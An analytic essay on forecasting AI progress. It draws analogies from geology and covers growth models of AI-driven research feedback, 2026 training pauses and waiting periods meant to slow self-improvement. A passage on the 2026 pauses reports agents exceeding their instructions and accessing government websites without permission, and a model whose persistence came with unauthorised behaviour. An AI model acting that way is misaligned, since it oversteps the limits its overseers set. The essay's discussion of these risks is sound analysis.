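Sadler found that measured rates of sediment buildup depend on the length of time over which geologists measure them. Similarly, the apparent size of a jump in AI depends on how often people observe it. Suppose an ability doubles every four months inside a company's laboratory. If the company releases a model every six months, the public sees the ability rise by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, with each release. Engineers who test a saved copy of the model every week see it rise by about 4 percent between tests. The public might therefore call each release a leap even though the engineers saw steady growth.

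Whether a jump is too large by DeepMind's standard depends partly on how often someone tests. If the ability becomes dangerous at twice the level of the last release, the next release will already be at 1.4 times the dangerous level. Engineers who test every week would see the ability approach the dangerous level for about four months. This assumes that progress is spread evenly over the weeks, which may be untrue if the last stage of training adds a lot quickly. They would then have to test more often during that stage.

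In this example, the doubling time is four months whether one tests weekly or twice a year, and only the size of the steps differs. The full Sadler effect appears in the public record, where the best model stays the same for months and then improves in a day. The measured rate of progress is therefore very high across a release day and zero between releases.

Estimating the pace from two models released close together is therefore risky. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Taken alone, their estimated time horizons imply a doubling every two months, nearly twice as fast as the latest trend. The wide uncertainty in the estimate for Opus 4.6 makes the comparison even less reliable.

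Geologists may have misread the recent record in a similar way. Sediment seems to have built up much faster over the past five million years than before, and some researchers attribute this to a more changeable climate. Schumer and Jerolmack suggest the speedup could be an illusion, because geologists usually measure young deposits over short intervals and old ones over long intervals. A doubling time fitted to many AI models over several years is less prone to this problem than a comparison of just two models. But anyone who claims progress has recently sped up should compare periods of similar length.

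### Extending a trend that nobody can explain

Forecasters know roughly how fast companies can build data centres, but they don't know why scaling works or how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. Astral Codex Ten argues that people in this position should expect a trend to continue and distrust anyone who insists it is about to level off. Every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-shaped curve, but people often predict the bend too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilise, and energy forecasters expected solar power's growth to slow, long before either happened.

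In an example from AI, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in February 2026 that METR's time horizon was following an S-curve and would soon flatten. That same day, according to *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the American think tank FAI, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend.

These examples don't show how often such predictions fail, because Astral Codex Ten chose them for being famous mistakes. The same essay includes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster.

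The essay recommends Lindy's law for trends that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend of age t has an s/(t + s) chance of ending within a further time s. If the present era of AI began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 2/9, or 22 percent, chance of ending within two years.

This answer depends on when the trend began. The essay applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024. Counting from that date, the trend was about two years and eight months old in December 2026, and the chance of another change within two years is 43 percent. The rule also doesn't predict whether the next change will be a slowdown or a further speed-up. It supports the essay's claim that nobody should assume a plateau, but it gives almost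 as much reason to doubt that the present pace will last.

The forecasts for 2026 fit this mixed verdict. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is roughly twice that, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. An error of one doubling in a year is small compared with the error of predicting a plateau, but it still surprised people who were watching closely.

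Understanding a mechanism doesn't always lead to a better forecast. Kelvin had a precise theory of how the Earth cooled, but it misled him because heat moved in a way he had ruled out. An AI forecaster with a detailed model of research feedback could make the same kind of mistake by leaving out, for example, how long experiments take. For the next year or two, extending the recent trend is probably safer than relying on such a model alone, if the forecast allows for another change of pace.

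The case for extrapolation weakens if AI takes over most of the research. Two of the main drivers of progress, research effort and better algorithms, would then come mostly from AI. This would be a new process with an age of zero, so under Lindy's law, after one month it would have only an even chance of lasting another month.

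## Where deliberate design breaks the comparison

Hutton believed that the Earth was designed, but he thought the design was finished. It worked through rivers and volcanoes, which behaved the same way whatever geologists learned about them. AI developers are still designing their systems. They use existing models to build better ones, aim their research at chosen goals, and change their plans when they see what a model can do. These differences make the Earth's history a poorer guide to AI, though they don't all point towards faster or more sudden progress.

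### Feedback from AI to AI research

A river that cuts down its bed makes its own slope gentler, so it tends to erode more slowly over time. Some geological processes speed themselves up. When a lake drains through a tunnel under an ice dam, the moving water melts the tunnel walls, which lets more water through. But the flood ends when the lake is empty, and geologists can measure the lake beforehand. Research feedback could speed up AI progress in a similar way, but nobody knows how much is left to discover.

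The growth model that Shah and colleagues discuss becomes very simple once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A is the efficiency of AI software, then

dA/dt = k · A^γ

The left side is how fast efficiency rises. On the right, k sets the starting pace, and γ describes how strongly current efficiency affects further progress. In the fuller model, γ is 1 + λ − β, so it is above 1 whenever the *returns to research*, λ/β, are above 1.

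Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year. When γ is 1, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 in the first year, which is realistic because better algorithms multiplied it by about 2.8 a year between 2012 and 2023. By contrast, a river that cuts the same depth every year has a γ of 0.

| γ | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 19 |
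| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 12.9 | 3,125 |

After one year, the case with γ = 1.2 is only about 12 percent ahead of ordinary exponential growth. Errors in measuring software efficiency could easily hide this difference. Three years later, the γ = 1.2 case is ahead by a factor of 57.

With γ at 1.2, efficiency (A) becomes infinite after exactly five years, because A^(−0.2) starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 a year until it reaches zero. Efficiency rises by about 0.3 percent on the first day, 1.4 percent on the first day of the fifth year, and 15 percent on a day five weeks before the end. Each day's growth is only slightly faster than the previous day's, so a forecaster waiting for a jump as a warning would never see one. The formula must fail at some point before year five, but it can't be used to work out when.

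### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate the returns by comparing progress with the effort behind it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the pace of software progress with the growing number of human researchers needed to sustain it. If efficiency doubles once each time the number of researchers doubles, the returns are 1, and if it doubles twice, they are 2. But researchers also got more computing power as their numbers grew, so crediting them with all the progress exaggerates what extra AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

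Chess provides the best data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* studies Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers estimate how much each update improves its play. The paper converts these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The result is the estimate of 0.83 (standard error 0.15) that Shah and colleagues cite.

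If β is 1, a return of 0.83 makes γ 0.83 as well, and in the example above efficiency would grow about 21-fold in four years. But the 95 percent interval for the returns runs from about 0.54 to 1.12. Efficiency would grow about 10-fold in four years at the low end, and more than 230-fold at the high end, where it would become infinite after a little over eight years. So forecasters can't tell from even the best available measurement whether to expect a slowdown or an explosion.

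Epoch AI's higher estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software are less reliable because each relies on a single figure for the average rate of progress. Two of them also measure how much computing or practice a program needs to learn, while the model requires how much computing it needs to run. Estimates for the American economy as a whole are far lower, at 0.25 to 0.32. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that targeted experiments would be more useful than further estimates from such weak data. That seems right, especially since METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast is evidence of feedback but doesn't establish the value of γ.

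### What experiments and hardware allow

The simple model assumes that progress depends only on thinking. If it did, progress could be very fast, as an Astral Codex Ten essay on a growth model by the forecaster Tom Davidson shows. Suppose that 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that by the time AI can replace those researchers, a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the computing power used to train such an AI could then run 100 million copies of it, which would do the work in about two weeks.

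But the copies might spend most of their time waiting. They need computing power for experiments, a large training run takes months, and faster chips require new factories. Davidson represents these bottlenecks with a standard economic formula. In a simple version that gives equal weight to research labour L and computing power C, research output is

(½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a lower ρ means that a shortage of one input does more to limit the other. Davidson sets ρ at −0.5. If computing power stays the same, ten times as much labour then yields only 2.3 times as much research, a hundred times as much yields 3.3 times, and no amount of labour yields more than four times.

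Even with this limit, AI in Davidson's 2023 model went from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to all of them in only about three years, partly because investment and better hardware kept adding computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, making the bottlenecks much tighter can prevent the explosion, but this requires values that don't match what economists observe elsewhere. The usual values may not apply to an economy with 100 million artificial researchers, though, since nobody has observed one.

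Epoch AI points out that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because faster chips let researchers try more complicated ideas. If so, software progress would slow on a fixed stock of chips, even if past returns looked high. But if AI improves chips as well as software, runaway growth can happen at returns too low for software alone to produce it.

### Whether aiming at a goal smooths progress

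Feedback can make AI progress much faster than anything in geology, but deliberate design might also make it smoother. Christiano argued in 2018 that developers who look for useful improvements will find the easy ones early, leaving fewer large ones to find suddenly. The size of the field should help too, as Shah and colleagues argue. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of independent contributions, each typically varying by as much as its average size. With four contributions, the total typically varies by half its average, but with a hundred it varies by only a tenth. This smoothing fails if one contribution is far larger than the rest, or if a single idea improves everything at once.

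Electronics is a good test of the argument because manufacturers have spent decades improving specifications listed in catalogues. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) uses 1.74 million component records from two distributors to track capabilities such as the clock speed of memory chips. The measure for each year is the value that only the top 1 percent of products exceeded, or the previous record if that was higher. A rise of more than about 26 percent counts as a substantial advance, and consecutive years with such advances count as one episode.

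In 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong picked by hand, 49 of 63 episodes, or 77.8 percent, lasted a single observed year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3 percent of the gain, whereas steady exponential growth would have supplied a third each year. Exceptions included memory clock speeds, which rose more gradually, and the output current of one kind of voltage regulator, which hardly changed.

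Chance alone would also produce short episodes, so this is weaker evidence for punctuated equilibrium than it looks. In a larger sample of 204 capabilities, 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 percent, included an advance. If advances happened at random at that rate, 11 percent of them would be followed by another in the next year, so about 89 percent of episodes would last one year, a larger share than M'Hamdi and Jeong found. The three-year figure has a similar problem, because a period chosen for its large first gain will usually have most of its gain in the first year.

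M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their way of keeping records creates steps, and that they would need to compare their results with models of smooth progress and of rare random events. Their evidence still counts against steady, rapid growth in most of the 29 capabilities. Many companies were competing to improve known quantities, yet the records stayed flat for years and then rose sharply, so directed search evidently doesn't guarantee smooth progress in any one quantity.

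One possible cause is the cost of switching. A customer who buys a better component may have to redesign and retest the product around it. M'Hamdi and Jeong propose a simple formula for the smallest improvement worth adopting, d·C/w, where C is the cost of switching, w is the yearly value of one unit of improvement, and d is the rate at which future benefits lose value. Suppose every 10 percent of extra speed is worth $1,000 a year, switching costs $12,000, and benefits lose value at 25 percent a year. The customer needs three units, or 30 percent more speed, so a manufacturer has little reason to offer a part that is only 10 percent faster. M'Hamdi and Jeong had no price or sales data to test this.

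Switching costs probably matter less in AI, since a company that rents a model over the internet can often move to the next version by changing a line of code. But a large training run is expensive however small the improvement it delivers, so developers still have a reason to save up ideas and use them all in the next run.

In the second part of the study, M'Hamdi and Jeong tested whether the catalogues could be used to predict the next advance. They first made forecasts from the history of each record alone, then added twenty facts about the products on sale, such as how many there were and how strongly manufacturers competed. The added data made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the fuller model's forecast chance of an advance was between 30 and 40 percent, one happened only 10 percent of the time.

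This is a caution for anyone who hopes to improve an AI forecast by adding market facts, such as the number of rival models. The catalogues can't test DeepMind's assumption that progress is smooth relative to inputs, because they contain nothing about research spending or effort. They also omit prototypes that never went on sale, so some of the steps may reflect when companies chose to sell a better part.

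AI would also need a different threshold for an advance. At 2.8-fold growth a year, AI software becomes 26 percent more efficient in less than three months. Applied to yearly measurements, M'Hamdi and Jeong's rule would count 2012 to 2023 as one unbroken episode. Electronics is therefore evidence that long pauses and sharp gains can occur under deliberate effort, but not a guide to how often they will occur in AI.

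### Abilities that nobody specified

One objection is that trained models are only partly designed, and so belong somewhere between a memory chip and a river. An electronics engineer decides a chip's clock speed. An AI developer chooses the data, the size of the network and what to reward, and then has to find out what the model can do. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI says it wants to justify each major training run with a structured argument of the kind that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. It acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make equally rigorous for AI because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

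The objection is right about individual abilities, and it weakens the case for smooth progress for the reason Ngo gave in reply to Christiano. Developers may also get unwanted traits along with the ones they want. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

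However, even partial design makes AI unlike a river. A farmer who breeds cows for milk doesn't specify their genes and may also get less fertile cows, but can inspect the calves and choose which to breed. OpenAI had a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, and announced on 28 September that it was delaying the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Feedback doesn't depend on complete design either, since a model can speed up research with abilities nobody planned.

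The objection matters most for how well developers can react. An engineer can calculate the strength of an aircraft wing before anyone builds it, but AI developers must train a model at least partly before they can measure its abilities. They can respond only to the abilities they think to test, so being free to withhold a model doesn't protect against a dangerous ability that nobody tests for.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

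People usually can't change the geological process that threatens them. Oklahoma is one of a few exceptions. Oil companies there caused many earthquakes by pumping wastewater underground, and the number fell after regulators restricted the pumping. In AI, this kind of control is normal, because the people who could be alarmed by a trend include those who produce it.

OpenAI used that control several times in 2026. In August it paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, attributes the response to the break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. So OpenAI was responding both to harm that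 had already happened and to an ability that could cause more.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October. Beaumont reports that before the pause, OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had tightened security and cut its frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

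In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in AI, partly because it had been advancing so quickly since the summer. On 30 November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

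In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. This is a problem for anyone who assigns the same chance of disaster to every new generation of models, because greater care could lower that chance and greater haste could raise it. But the argument also suits a company that has decided to keep building, and Anthropic's care can't determine how careful its competitors are.

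### How much a delay delays

These decisions may do little to change the course of AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. By January its researchers will have six more weeks of ideas and experiments to use in the postponed run, which should make up for most of the lost time.

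Outsiders also can't easily tell a pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. In the discussion under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a deception. Neither had any evidence about Anthropic's schedule. A forecaster who assumes that every announced pause reduces the inputs to progress could be wrong.

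Amodei has also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which developers would not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Amodei compares the idea to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because a waiting period weakens the feedback each time a new model arrives.

In the simple growth model, stopping all research once for six weeks would delay the runaway in the γ = 1.2 case by six weeks. If every improvement instead had to wait two months before it could help with research, progress over the next two months would depend only on software that already exists. Growth would still speed up, but efficiency couldn't become infinite on any date. With β at 1, efficiency would reach about 145 after four years instead of 3,125, and about 1,300 after five years.

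This example exaggerates the likely benefit, because it assumes that AI does all the research from the start and that nothing else contributes. Forecasters who use more detailed models expect much shorter delays:

| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Fully automated AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14 days | AI that can do nearly all office work | about 4 weeks |
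| 60–90 days | Fully automated AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all office work | about 3.5–5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he stresses that they are highly uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation. They explain that during the wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

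The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would delay those capabilities by 84 days only if all research stopped during each wait.

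Competition limits how much longer a company will wait on its own. Amodei calls a six-week wait very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. If he is right about the time needed, developers have some ability to react to danger, but it is currently much too weak. Forecasters can't assume that companies will act together and stop when they see danger.

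### Forecasts that people act on

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. A geologist who forecasts an earthquake needs no such condition, because publishing the forecast does not change how the fault behaves.

An invented example shows how publication can matter. Suppose that fully automated AI research has a 60 percent chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody slows down, and a 20 percent chance if developers do. Suppose also that alarming forecasts make a slowdown more likely, so that publishing a probability p leads to a slowdown with probability p. If a forecaster publishes 60 percent, the true chance falls to 36 percent. To be right after publication, the forecast has to satisfy

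p = 0.6(1 − p) + 0.2p

which gives about 43 percent. The forecaster can find this number only by predicting how people will respond, and a perfect model of the technology would not be enough.

People can also respond by speeding up. Davidson's model includes a "wakeup time", when investors realise how important AI is and start spending far more on it. In early 2023 he guessed this would happen around 2034. Later that year, Astral Codex Ten asked whether it had already happened. Evidence that AI is becoming powerful may lead a safety team to ask for a delay and investors to pay for more chips. The effect on progress depends on which response is larger.
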